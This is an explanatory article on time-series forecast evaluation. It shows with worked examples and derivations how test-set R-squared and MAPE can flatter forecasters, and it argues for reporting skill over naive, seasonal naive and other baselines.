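# Can R-squared and MAPE Overstate the Quality of Time-Series Forecasters, and What Should Be Reported Instead?

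## What do R-squared and MAPE measure in a forecasting test?

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive moments, such as a share's closing price each day or the load on a power grid each hour. Forecasting a series means estimating its future values from its past ones, sometimes with the help of other data such as the weather or a planned price cut. People tend to judge a forecaster, whether it is a rule of thumb, a statistical model or a large neural network, by one or two numbers. Two of the most common are R-squared, which cannot exceed 1, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is better the closer it is to zero. A forecast that repeats the last known value can sometimes achieve an R-squared of 0.98 or a MAPE of 2 per cent, so such figures do not by themselves show that a forecaster is good. Interpreting them requires knowing how the two scores work and what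 kind of test produced them.

### Origins, horizons and test periods

The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster may use. The horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the target, so with daily data, a forecast made on Monday evening for Thursday has a horizon of three. To test a forecaster, its developers split the record into an earlier training period and a later test period. They fit the model on the training period and compare its forecasts with the actual values in the test period. They test on later data because a flexible model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still fail to predict later values.

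In a fixed-origin evaluation, all forecasts start from one origin, usually the end of the training period. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the origin moves forward and the forecaster issues new forecasts at each stop. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, illustrates this with a series of 25 observations. The forecaster first predicts observations 16 to 18 from origin 15, and the origin then advances one observation at a time to 22, where only three values are left to predict. This produces eight forecasts at each of three horizons, instead of the one that a fixed origin would give. With only one forecast per horizon, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one.

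The two designs also mix horizons differently. With a fixed origin, a single series needs a long horizon to yield many forecasts, while a rolling origin can yield many forecasts at one horizon. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that predicting one step ahead and 400 steps ahead are different problems, with different useful inputs and attainable accuracy.

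As the forecast origin advances, developers can let the training data grow (an expanding window) or drop the oldest observation each time (a window of constant length). *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of retail forecasting models, uses an expanding window, partly because some of its series are short. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), a test on the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, also uses an expanding window and retrains its models before each of 18 one-step forecasts. Retraining this often is optional, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that users of machine-learning models more often keep the fitted model and feed it the new observations. With or without retraining, the forecaster in a one-step rolling test has access to the latest true value before each forecast.

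### Autocorrelation and the naive forecast

How much that latest value helps depends on the autocorrelation of the series, its correlation with its own earlier values. At lag 1 each value forms a pair with the one before it, at lag 7 with the one seven steps back. Writing y for a value and ȳ for the mean of the series, the usual estimate at lag k is

sum of (y − ȳ) × (y from k steps earlier − ȳ), divided by the sum of (y − ȳ)².

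Hourly temperatures have a lag-1 autocorrelation close to 1, since a warm hour mostly follows another warm hour. Coin tosses have one near zero.

A random walk is a series whose next value is the present value plus an unpredictable step. If the steps average zero, nothing in the past indicates whether the next one will go up or down, so the best forecast is the present value. This naive forecast, also called persistence, repeats the last observation at every horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues stress that any more complex method that beats it on a pure random walk has done so by chance. They count stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to random walks in practice.

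The naive forecast is a weak choice for a seasonal series. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple demand forecasts, explains that this forecast always lags behind the seasonal swing, while the historical mean is too low in the high season and too high in the low season. The seasonal naive forecast instead repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. For example, it would predict the grid load at eight o'clock next Monday to be the same as the load at eight o'clock this Monday.

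### The scores

Let y now be an outcome in the test period, f the forecast of it, and e = y − f the error. The basic scores are then:

- MAE, the mean absolute error = average of |e|
- RMSE, the root mean squared error = √(average of e²)
- MAPE = 100 × average of |e / y|
- Test-set R-squared = 1 − (sum of e²) / (sum of (y − ȳ)²), where ȳ is the mean of the outcomes in the test period

MAE and RMSE are in the same units as the data, such as megawatts or dollars, but RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Errors of 4 and 4 give an MAE and RMSE of 4, whereas errors of 1 and 7 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 5. The choice of measure also affects which forecast is best. Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimises the expected absolute error. The mean and median can be far apart when the data are lopsided, such as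 sales data with many zero days.

MAE and RMSE are expressed in the units of the data, so they can't compare forecast accuracy between a series in megawatts and one in dollars. MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by the outcome, which makes it easy to explain to a manager. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that most textbooks recommended MAPE and that it had been the main measure in the M-competition, a large forecasting contest of 1982. They advised against it, in part because it is undefined when an outcome is zero.

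R-squared also removes the units. It divides the forecaster's squared error by the squared error from forecasting ȳ, the mean of the test period, every time, then subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means no errors, 0 means the same squared error as the constant forecast, and there is no lower limit. Nobody could have issued that constant forecast, though, because the mean of the test period is unknown until the period is over.

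Other comparisons are possible, and the general form is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecaster) / (error of a baseline)

A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. Test-set R-squared is a skill score that uses squared errors and the test mean as the baseline. Meteorologists more often use persistence or climatology, the long-term average for the place and season, as the baseline. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by and for meteorologists, explains that forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather was easier to forecast, and that a skill score takes this into account.

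### Three quantities called R-squared

So far R-squared has had one meaning, but published figures under that name can be any of at least three quantities. One is the fit on the training data, which comes from the same formula with the model's fitted values in place of forecasts. For an ordinary regression it lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the variance that the model explains. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, warn that this reading does not carry over to new data, where the value can fall below zero. It then compares two predictors, the model and a plain average, and a negative value means that the average won. (Their average comes from the training data, so their baseline, unlike the test mean, is one that a forecaster could have used.)

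Test-set R-squared is the quantity in the list above. R-squared can also mean the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The two are equal on training data for a least-squares regression with a constant term, but they can differ greatly on new data.

Suppose the outcomes are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the forecasts are 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38. Every forecast is exactly 10 units too high, so the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 1, and the squared correlation is also 1. But the squared errors add up to 500, while the squared distances of the outcomes from their mean of 24 add up to 40. Test-set R-squared is therefore 1 − 500/40 = −11.5.

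A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let r be the correlation, k the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes, and b the average error divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. Then, for any set of forecasts,

test-set R-squared = r² − (r − k)² − b²

The term with k penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the term with b penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Least squares makes both terms zero on the training data, but they may not be zero on later data. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, calculates the average gap between the squared correlation and R-squared for regression models predicting observations left out of the fit. When a least-squares model does no better than the mean, so that its expected R-squared is zero, the squared correlation is still about half the share of variance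 that the predictors explain in the population. Her results are for independent observations, not time series, but the identity above holds for both.

This confusion appears in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts. The paper defines its main score with the test-period mean, then describes it as equivalent to regressing the outcomes on the predictions. Such a regression gives the squared correlation, which for the five forecasts above would be 1, not −11.5. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) avoid the ambiguity in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They label the correlation as such and report it with the RMSE, the MAPE and the results of a naive forecast for the S&P 500 share index.

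Even researchers who define R-squared as one minus a ratio of squared errors use different baselines in the denominator. Research on share returns usually uses the historical average, which *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) computes from the preceding 400 observations. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve (an equation that links inflation to unemployment), uses a random walk. At a horizon of three, every model in that study had a negative R-squared, the lowest being −0.93. The models were therefore less accurate than the random walk, though they could still have a respectable R-squared against the test mean. Tarald Kvålseth classified eight formulas for R-squared in 1985, according to *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to kvr2, a teaching package for the statistics language R.

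### Six observations by hand

For example, a shop sells 100 loaves on the last day of the training period. The test covers the next six days. Each forecast is made one day ahead with a rolling origin, so the naive forecast for each day is the previous day's sales.

| Day | Outcome | Forecaster | Error | Naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 105 | −3 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 104 | 107 | −3 | 102 | 2 |
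| 3 | 103 | 105 | −2 | 104 | −1 |
| 4 | 107 | 110 | −3 | 103 | 4 |
| 5 | 109 | 111 | −2 | 107 | 2 |
| 6 | 111 | 114 | −3 | 109 | 2 |

The forecaster's absolute errors add up to 16 and its squared errors to 44. For the naive forecast, the sums are 13 and 33. The outcomes have a mean of 106, and their squared distances from it add up to 64, so test-set R-squared is 1 − 44/64 for the forecaster and 1 − 33/64 for the naive forecast. To get the MAPE, divide each day's absolute error by that day's outcome, which gives 3/102 on the first day, and average the results.

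| Score | Forecaster | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (loaves) | 2.67 | 2.17 |
| RMSE (loaves) | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| MAPE | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Test-set R-squared | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Squared correlation | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A developer could truthfully advertise this forecaster with an "R-squared" of 0.98 and a MAPE of 2.5 per cent. But repeating yesterday's sales would have given a lower MAE, so the forecaster's skill score on the MAE is 1 − 16/13, or −0.23. The high correlation still has some value. If the baker had learned from earlier forecasts that they run about 2.7 loaves too high and had subtracted that amount, no error would have exceeded one loaf. The squared correlation measures how good the forecasts could be after such a correction, while the other four scores measure the forecasts as they stand.

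The naive forecast's own figures depend just as much on the test. With a fixed origin, the forecast would have been 100 loaves for all six days. Its MAPE would then rise from 2.0 to 5.6 per cent and its test-set R-squared would fall from 0.48 to −3.4, even though the sales and the forecasting rule are the same. No constant forecast can score above zero on this R-squared, because the best constant is the test mean, which scores zero. A MAPE of 4 per cent would be poor compared with the naive forecast's result in the first test and good compared with its result in the second, so the score alone doesn't show how good a forecaster is.

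## Why can R-squared be close to 1 when a forecaster adds nothing?

Test-set R-squared compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of the test-period mean, so a value close to 1 shows only that the forecaster's errors were much smaller. That mean can be easy to beat. Suppose a share price climbs from $80 to $120 during a test, moving by about $1 a day. The test mean of $100 is then off by $10 on average, while the previous day's price is off by about $1. Repeating the previous day's price, which requires no model, gives an R-squared of about 0.99.

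Hydrologists call the R-squared formula the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, and they have adapted it for seasonal series since at least 1978 (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026, *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*).

Anyone who knows the R-squared of the naive forecast on the same test can work out the skill over the naive forecast, because the squared error of the mean appears in both figures and cancels out:

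skill over the naive forecast = 1 − (1 − R-squared of the forecaster) / (1 − R-squared of the naive forecast)

A forecaster with an R-squared of 0.98 has a skill of 0.17 if the naive forecast's R-squared is 0.976, zero if it is 0.98, and −0.33 if it is 0.985.

### Series that return to their mean

How well the naive forecast scores depends on the autocorrelation. The simplest case is a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Let σ² be its variance and p its autocorrelation at lag 1, and suppose the test is long enough for the test mean to be close to the true mean. Forecasting the mean every time then gives an average squared error of σ². The error of a one-step naive forecast is the difference between two neighbouring values, and its average square is

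σ² + σ² − 2pσ² = 2(1 − p)σ².

Dividing by σ² and subtracting the result from 1 gives the naive forecast a test-set R-squared of 2p − 1.

A better forecast allows for the tendency of a stationary series to return to its mean. If the values are measured from the mean, this forecast is p times the last value. Its average squared error is

σ² + p²σ² − 2p²σ² = (1 − p²)σ²,

so its R-squared is p². Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive the same error and treat this forecast as a reference method, since it requires only the mean and one autocorrelation. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, the forecast is 70 per cent of the last measurement plus 30 per cent of the mean, and the expected squared error is about half the variance. In a first-order autoregression, where each value is p times the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, nothing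 in the past of the series can improve on this forecast.

| Lag-1 autocorrelation | R-squared, naive forecast | R-squared, best forecast | Cut in the naive squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.9025 | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.9801 | 0.5% |

The last column is (1 − p)/2, so the room for improvement shrinks as the naive forecast's R-squared rises. At an autocorrelation of 0.95, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the process would raise R-squared from 0.900 to 0.9025 and cut the squared error by only 2.5 per cent. The remaining 9.75 per cent of the variance comes from shocks that nobody could predict from the series itself.

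These formulas are accurate only when the test is much longer than the memory of the series. In a test of 50 observations with p = 0.95, the series doesn't have time to vary fully around its true mean. The test mean therefore tends to be close to the observations, and their expected squared distance from the test mean is only about half of σ². The naive forecast's R-squared is then about 0.80.

For longer horizons, the autocorrelation at the corresponding lag replaces p. The naive forecast beats the mean only while this autocorrelation is above 0.5, which is the case for 13 steps in a first-order autoregression with p = 0.95. When the autocorrelation has fallen to zero, the naive forecast has twice the squared error of the mean and an R-squared of −1. Its RMSE is then √2 times that of the mean, the limit that *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives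 for persistence relative to climatology. In that paper, the model's weather forecasts count as useful only when they beat both baselines.

Voyant and colleagues found this pattern in seasonally adjusted temperatures, where the mix of last value and mean had an RMSE about 3 per cent lower than persistence one step ahead and 28 per cent lower ten steps ahead. Murphy (1992) points out in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that the best such mix is more accurate than either of its components, so using it as the baseline lowers skill scores. Meteorologists had known this for about 30 years and generally agreed that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, but Murphy saw little effect on their practice.

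### Series that wander

A random walk doesn't return to a fixed mean, so the test mean is an even weaker baseline. Let s² be the average squared step and n the number of one-step forecasts in the test. The naive forecast misses each outcome by one step, so its squared errors add up to about ns².

The squared distances from the test mean take a little more work. For any set of n numbers, these distances add up to the squared differences between all pairs of numbers, divided by n. Two values of a random walk that lie d steps apart have an expected squared difference of ds², and the test contains n − d such pairs. Summing (n − d)ds² over every d from 1 to n − 1 gives n(n² − 1)s²/6. After division by n, the expected total is (n² − 1)s²/6, or about n²s²/6 in a long test. Dividing ns² by this leaves 6/n, and therefore

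R-squared of the naive forecast on a random walk ≈ 1 − 6/n.

The naive forecast's R-squared is 0.88 with 50 steps, 0.976 with 250 steps (roughly a year of trading days), and 0.994 with 1,000 steps. The forecast is no more accurate in the longer tests, since its typical error is still one step, but the series has had more time to move away from its own average. A longer test therefore raises R-squared even when the forecaster has zero skill over the naive forecast, so it makes little sense to compare R-squared values from tests of different lengths.

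The test mean is a weak baseline. For a random walk over n days, its average squared error is about n/6 times the average squared daily step, the same as for a naive forecast made n/6 days ahead. Beating the test mean in a 250-day test is therefore about as hard as beating a naive forecast made 42 trading days earlier. A naive forecast j days ahead has an R-squared of about 1 − 6j/n, which over 250 days is 0.88 for forecasts a week ahead (five trading days) and only 0.50 for forecasts a month ahead (21 trading days).

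The value 1 − 6/n comes from a ratio of two averages, and results from individual tests vary around it because some random walks wander more than others. Over 250 steps, half of all random walks give the naive forecast an R-squared above about 0.966, and nine in ten give one between about 0.89 and 0.99. So two models with values of 0.93 and 0.98 on different shares may both be repeating yesterday's price.

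A trend raises R-squared further. If a random walk drifts upwards by a tenth of a typical step each day, the naive forecast's R-squared over 250 days rises from 0.976 to about 0.989. The best forecast adds the drift to the last value, but this reduces the squared error by only about 1 per cent.

A forecaster that is clearly worse than the naive forecast can still have a high R-squared. In the 250-day test, one with twice the naive forecast's squared error would score about 0.95. Sitaula and Opitz therefore treat an error figure on daily index closes as uninformative unless the naive forecast's error is reported beside it.

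### Levels and changes

Scoring the changes in a series instead of its levels removes most of this inflation. The predicted and actual changes are both measured from the last known value, so their difference is the original forecast error, and the sum of squared errors in the R-squared formula stays the same. The denominator shrinks because it now measures variation in the changes rather than in the levels.

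The naive forecast always predicts a change of zero, so its R-squared on the changes is zero if the changes in the test average zero, and negative otherwise. On the random walk of 250 steps, its R-squared therefore falls from 0.976 on the levels to about zero on the changes. On the stationary series with an autocorrelation of 0.95, the R-squared of the best possible forecast falls from 0.9025 to 0.025, which matches its 2.5 per cent reduction in squared error relative to the naive forecast.

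Researchers who forecast share returns (percentage changes in price) work with very small R-squared values. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gives AI research agents simulated return series to forecast, with a true R-squared of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per cent. In the 250-day test, a forecaster that explained 1 per cent of the variance of daily price changes would raise the R-squared on price levels from 0.976 to 0.97624. This improvement might be valuable to a trader, but rounding to three decimals would hide it.

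In 1979, the statistician David Pierce called the conventional R-squared a nebulous concept for time series, because some of the explained variation comes merely from the series' own past values. For the same reason, R-squared is very sensitive to differencing, which replaces levels with changes. Pierce's alternative measures how much a model adds to what the series' past already explains. The variance left to explain is the innovation variance, the average squared error of the best forecast from that past.

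Suppose electricity demand follows a first-order autoregression with variance σ² and an autocorrelation of 0.95. Its innovation variance is 0.0975σ², which is the average squared error of the best forecast from past demand alone. Pierce's version of R-squared gives that forecast a score of zero. If a forecaster that also uses weather data reduces the average squared error to 0.08σ², its ordinary R-squared is 0.92 on the levels and 0.20 on the changes, while Pierce's version gives 1 − 0.08/0.0975, or 0.18, in both cases.

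The innovation variance cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting a model to the series' past values, and the estimate depends on how well that model fits. *Estimation of the Prediction Error Variance and an R2 Measure* (Bhansali, 1993) compares three ways of doing this with autoregressive models and proposes a correction for bias. The naive forecast is a cruder baseline, but everyone who applies it to the same data will get the same number.

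### High R-squared values from unrelated series

The forecasters discussed so far had a relevant input, the last value of the series. *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) showed by simulation that a model can also have a high R-squared when its inputs are unrelated to the outcome.

They generated a random walk of 50 observations and regressed it on one to five other random walks, all independent of one another. Every walk started at 100 and moved by random steps with a standard deviation of 1. They ran each experiment 100 times, then did the same with the changes in the series. Their R-squared measures fit on the training data, adjusted for the number of explanatory series.

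| Unrelated explanatory series | Average R-squared, levels | Runs with R-squared above 0.7, levels | Average R-squared, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 8% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 25% | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 37% | 0.012 |

The standard significance test also failed. At the 5 per cent level, it should have found a relationship in about one run in 20. On the levels, it found a relationship in 76 per cent of runs with one explanatory series and in 96 per cent with five. On the changes, the rate was between 2 and 10 per cent. Wandering series tend to spend long stretches above or below their averages, so even independent ones often appear to move together or in opposite directions. Fifty such observations contain much less information than 50 independent ones, but the test treats them as equivalent.

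This can happen even when the series are not exact random walks. For two unrelated stationary series with an autocorrelation of 0.9 and only 20 observations, Granger and Newbold calculate an expected R-squared of 0.47. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947 to 1962. The corrected R-squared was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used changes.

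These results concern fitted regressions, and computing R-squared on a test set gives some protection against such misleading fits. Nothing keeps unrelated random walks together after the training period, so the forecasts usually miss. The squared correlation gives no such protection, because computing it amounts to a new fit on the test period. If one random walk were used as the forecasts of another, unrelated one over 50 steps, the squared correlation would be about 0.25 on average.

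McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, objects that a careful researcher would notice the problem because the residuals of such regressions are strongly autocorrelated. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard check, is near 2 for uncorrelated residuals and near 0 for strongly autocorrelated ones. It was below 1 in more than 99 per cent of his simulated regressions between two random walks. When he re-estimated the regressions with a correction for autocorrelation, the rate of false findings at the 5 per cent level fell from 67 to 9 per cent with 50 observations, and from 77 to 7 per cent with 100.

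McCallum's argument does not justify relying on R-squared, however. The residuals revealed the problem and a different model fixed it, but the problem could not be seen from R-squared alone. Granger and Newbold themselves wrote that strongly autocorrelated residuals show a misspecified equation whatever its R-squared. The same check is useful for one-step forecasts, because autocorrelated errors mean that the forecaster has not used all the information in the past of the series.

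### No single value marks a good forecast

No single R-squared value separates good forecasters from bad ones, because the highest attainable value depends on the series. *Measuring Predictability* (Diebold, 2015) gives the same answer to a similar question from a friend, who asked how large forecast errors could reasonably be relative to the standard deviation of the series. In a first-order autoregression, the highest attainable R-squared is the square of the autocorrelation, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the autocorrelation is 0.45, an R-squared of about 0.20 is the best that anyone can achieve from the past of the series. If it is 0.99, a forecaster with an R-squared of 0.95 has done much worse than the naive forecast, which scores 0.98.

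Predictability, on this view, is a property of the series as well as of the forecaster. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, an earlier paper with the same main title, propose to measure it as

1 − (expected loss of the best forecast j steps ahead) / (expected loss of the best forecast k steps ahead),

where k is a much longer horizon than j and the loss can be the squared error or another penalty. For white noise, a series of independent shocks, the measure is zero because recent values are no help. For a random walk with squared errors it is 1 − j/k. It therefore rises with k, much as the naive forecast's R-squared rises with the length of the test. The measure has to include the two horizons because a random walk has no finite long-run variance that could serve as a fixed yardstick.

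Diebold and Kilian estimated this measure for American investment spending after the Second World War, using quarterly data and a long horizon of 40 quarters. Private investment was almost 80 per cent predictable one quarter ahead, only about 20 per cent predictable a year ahead, and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. Within that total, investment in structures was still more than 20 per cent predictable after five years, whereas changes in business inventories were virtually unpredictable after one year. A score of 0.2 could therefore be close to the limit for one investment forecast and far below it for another. The estimates use only the past of each series, so a forecaster with other information could exceed them, and many have wide confidence intervals.

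### When the test mean is a fair baseline

Radtke (2025), in *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric*, argues that test-set R-squared deserves a better reputation than the R-squared of introductory statistics courses. Unlike R-squared on training data, it does not automatically improve when a model gains parameters. The test mean is also hard to beat in one respect, because it has no bias and predicts the total over the test period exactly.

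Radtke's example uses AirPassengers, a monthly series of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, and forecasts the final 12 months from a single origin at the end of 1959. Forecasting the mean of the training data gives a test-set R-squared of −8.24, because the industry was growing and that mean is far too low. The seasonal naive forecast reaches 0.54, from which Radtke concludes that it explains more than half of the variance around the test mean.

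In this test, a persistence forecast that repeats the last training value of 405,000 passengers for all 12 months has an R-squared of −0.91. If it were updated with each month's actual figure before predicting the next, it would score 0.49 on the same data. But even in Radtke's version of the test, the seasonal naive forecast's R-squared of 0.54 is modest. That forecast is too low in every month because traffic was still growing. Adding the average rise from 1958 to 1959, about 47,000 passengers per month, to each forecast increases the R-squared to 0.95.

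Radtke's other example is a contest with 120,000 dollars in prizes that the trading firm Jane Street ran on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants predicted an anonymised market variable, and the organisers scored them with

R-squared = 1 − (sum of w(y − f)²) / (sum of wy²),

where w is the weight of each observation. The baseline here is a forecast of zero, which Radtke considers hard to beat for expected financial returns. If y is the change in a price since the last observation and all weights are equal, this formula gives exactly the skill score against the naive forecast on squared errors, because a forecast of no change and a forecast that repeats the last price are the same thing. An R-squared of 0.01 on this scale is a real gain, while 0.98 would suggest an error in the test.

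Radtke also accepts other baselines in place of the test mean, such as the seasonal naive forecast where strong seasonality makes it consistently better. *Forecasting in the Fog* uses a random walk as the baseline. Its gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.51 six months ahead on the data available at the time of each forecast, so its squared error was about half that of the random walk.

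The defence holds for series on which the mean is hard to beat, such as returns and other changes with little autocorrelation, and stationary series at horizons where the autocorrelation is below 0.5. It can also hold for a seasonal series if the forecasts cover a full season from one origin and the seasonal naive forecast's score appears alongside. It does not hold for one-step forecasts of share prices, exchange rates, hourly temperatures or other strongly autocorrelated levels, where the naive forecast may have an R-squared of 0.9 or more.

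## When does a low percentage error say little about accuracy?

R-squared compares a forecaster's errors with the movement of the series during the test. MAPE compares them with the distance of the series from zero, which often has little to do with how hard the series is to forecast. If the outcomes stay close to some level, then roughly

MAPE ≈ 100 × MAE / level,

so a series that is high relative to its movements gives a low MAPE to almost any forecast. Suppose a quantity stays near 1,000 and changes by about 5 a day. The naive forecast then has a MAPE of about 0.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 to every outcome and every forecast reduces the MAPE to 0.05 per cent, while the MAE, the RMSE and R-squared stay exactly the same.

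Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared Google's pretrained forecaster TimesFM-3 with older statistical methods on artificial series. In one group, the values fluctuated around 100, and each deviation from 100 was 70 per cent of the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 2. Over the next 12 steps of such a series, the naive forecast has an expected MAPE of about 2.8 per cent, compared with about 2.1 per cent for the best possible forecast. The naive forecast's errors are therefore about a third larger, but the gap in MAPE is only 0.7 percentage points. The same problem arises with stock indices, whose daily movements are small relative to their level. Hewamalage and colleagues note that even a MAPE of 1 per cent could be high or low for a given series, and that a benchmark is needed to tell which.

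### Celsius and kelvin

Changing the units from Celsius to kelvin changes MAPE because it moves the zero. A 1-degree error at 20 degrees Celsius is an error of 5 per cent. In kelvin the same temperature is 293.15, so the same error is 0.34 per cent. Changing from dollars to cents doesn't affect MAPE, because it multiplies both the error and the outcome by 100.

| Actual temperature | Error of 1 °C, in Celsius | In Fahrenheit | In kelvin |
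|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 5% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| 1 °C | 100% | 5.3% | 0.36% |
| 0 °C | undefined | 5.6% | 0.37% |

Percentages make sense only if zero means there is none of the quantity, as with loaves of bread. Zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water. For this reason, Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* advises against using MAPE for temperature forecasts at all.

Percentage errors in kelvin aren't useful for judging a weather forecast, even though the kelvin scale has a meaningful zero. In a town with an average temperature of 10 °C, someone who forecasts 10 °C every day might be wrong by 8 degrees on average. In kelvin, that is a MAPE of about 2.8 per cent.

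### Zeros, small values and negative values

Zero outcomes, which leave MAPE undefined, are common in practice. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives two ordinary examples, the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series of intermittent demand, with sales in only 30 per cent of periods. The chance that a 12-period test contains no zeros is then about one in two million, so MAPE is undefined for practically all such series.

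Some software leaves periods with zero outcomes out of the MAPE. The sample code in NX-AI's *Forecast Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a pretrained forecaster, does this. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on scoring demand forecasts, objects that forecasts of 100 and 1,000 then count the same on a day without sales, although they would lead to very different production plans. If a product sells four units every other day and none on the days between, a forecast of four units every day would have a MAPE of zero under this rule, even though it predicts twice the actual total sales.

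*How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023) stresses that other treatments of zeros change both the score and the forecast that minimises it. For example, *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses a version of MAPE in which the error for a forecast f is f/(1 + f) when the outcome is zero. The forecast that minimises this error is never higher than the one that minimises ordinary MAPE, and for slow-selling products it can often be zero. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, reports which results are undefined instead of substituting an arbitrary constant.

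MAPE is still defined when outcomes are near zero, but those outcomes can dominate it. Suppose the electricity price is 50 euros in three hours and 1 euro in the fourth, and a forecaster is wrong by 5 euros each time. The percentage errors are 10, 10, 10 and 500, so the MAPE is 132.5 per cent. Without the fourth hour it would be 10 per cent. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) describes MAPE as uninformative for such prices because low-price periods usually determine its value. At peaks, a large error may be only a small percentage of the outcome. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this hides missed peaks in seasonal series such as electricity demand, where the peaks may matter most.

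When outcomes are negative, dividing by their absolute value keeps each percentage error positive but doesn't give it a useful meaning. If the forecast is a profit of 1 million dollars and the firm loses 1 million, the error is 2 million dollars, or 200 per cent. If the forecast is a loss of 98 million and the firm loses 100 million, the error is still 2 million dollars but only 2 per cent. Price changes, employment changes and normalised data regularly cross zero, so MAPE is a poor choice for them.

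### The forecast that MAPE rewards

Even when every outcome is positive, MAPE limits the percentage error of forecasts that are too low but not of those that are too high. A low forecast can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, which happens when the forecast is zero, unless negative forecasts are allowed. But a forecast of 5 for an outcome of 1 is wrong by 400 per cent.

MAPE is symmetric for a given outcome but not for a given forecast. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10 per cent. But a forecaster has to choose the forecast before knowing the outcome, and a forecast of 100 has an error of 100 per cent if the outcome is 50 and only 33 per cent if it is 150. This difference has made the subject confusing. In Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, the statistician Rob Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler described the direction of the penalty incorrectly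 in their 2006 paper.

A forecaster who wants a low MAPE should therefore forecast low. Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin demonstrated this with a six-sided die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71 per cent. A forecast of 4 gives 81 per cent, 3 gives 61 per cent, and 2 gives 52 per cent, the lowest possible. Even a forecast of 1, which is never too high, gives 59 per cent, a lower error than forecasting the true average. According to SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011), forecasters whose only goal is a low MAPE will deliberately forecast too little, and the company may keep running out of stock.

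MAPE favors low forecasts because it weights each absolute error by 1/y. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it. With equal weights, as in the MAE, the two effects balance at the median. Weights of 1/y make low outcomes count for more, so the balance point moves down. For a fair die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. Half of that is 1.225. The first outcome has a weight of 1 and the first two together have 1.5, so the weights pass the halfway point at 2, which is the forecast that minimizes the expected MAPE.

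*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that, in general, if outcomes have a probability density g(y), the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to g(y)/y. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and users of machine learning, repeats this result. The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is never above the ordinary median of the outcomes.

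The difference can be large for skewed data such as sales. Suppose an outcome y is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The median of y is then 1 and its mean is about 1.65. Dividing the density by y shifts the mean of the logarithm to −1, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

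| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Expected RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 0.37 (best for MAPE) | 68% | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| 1 (median) | 113% | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| 1.65 (mean) | 197% | 1.26 | 2.16 |

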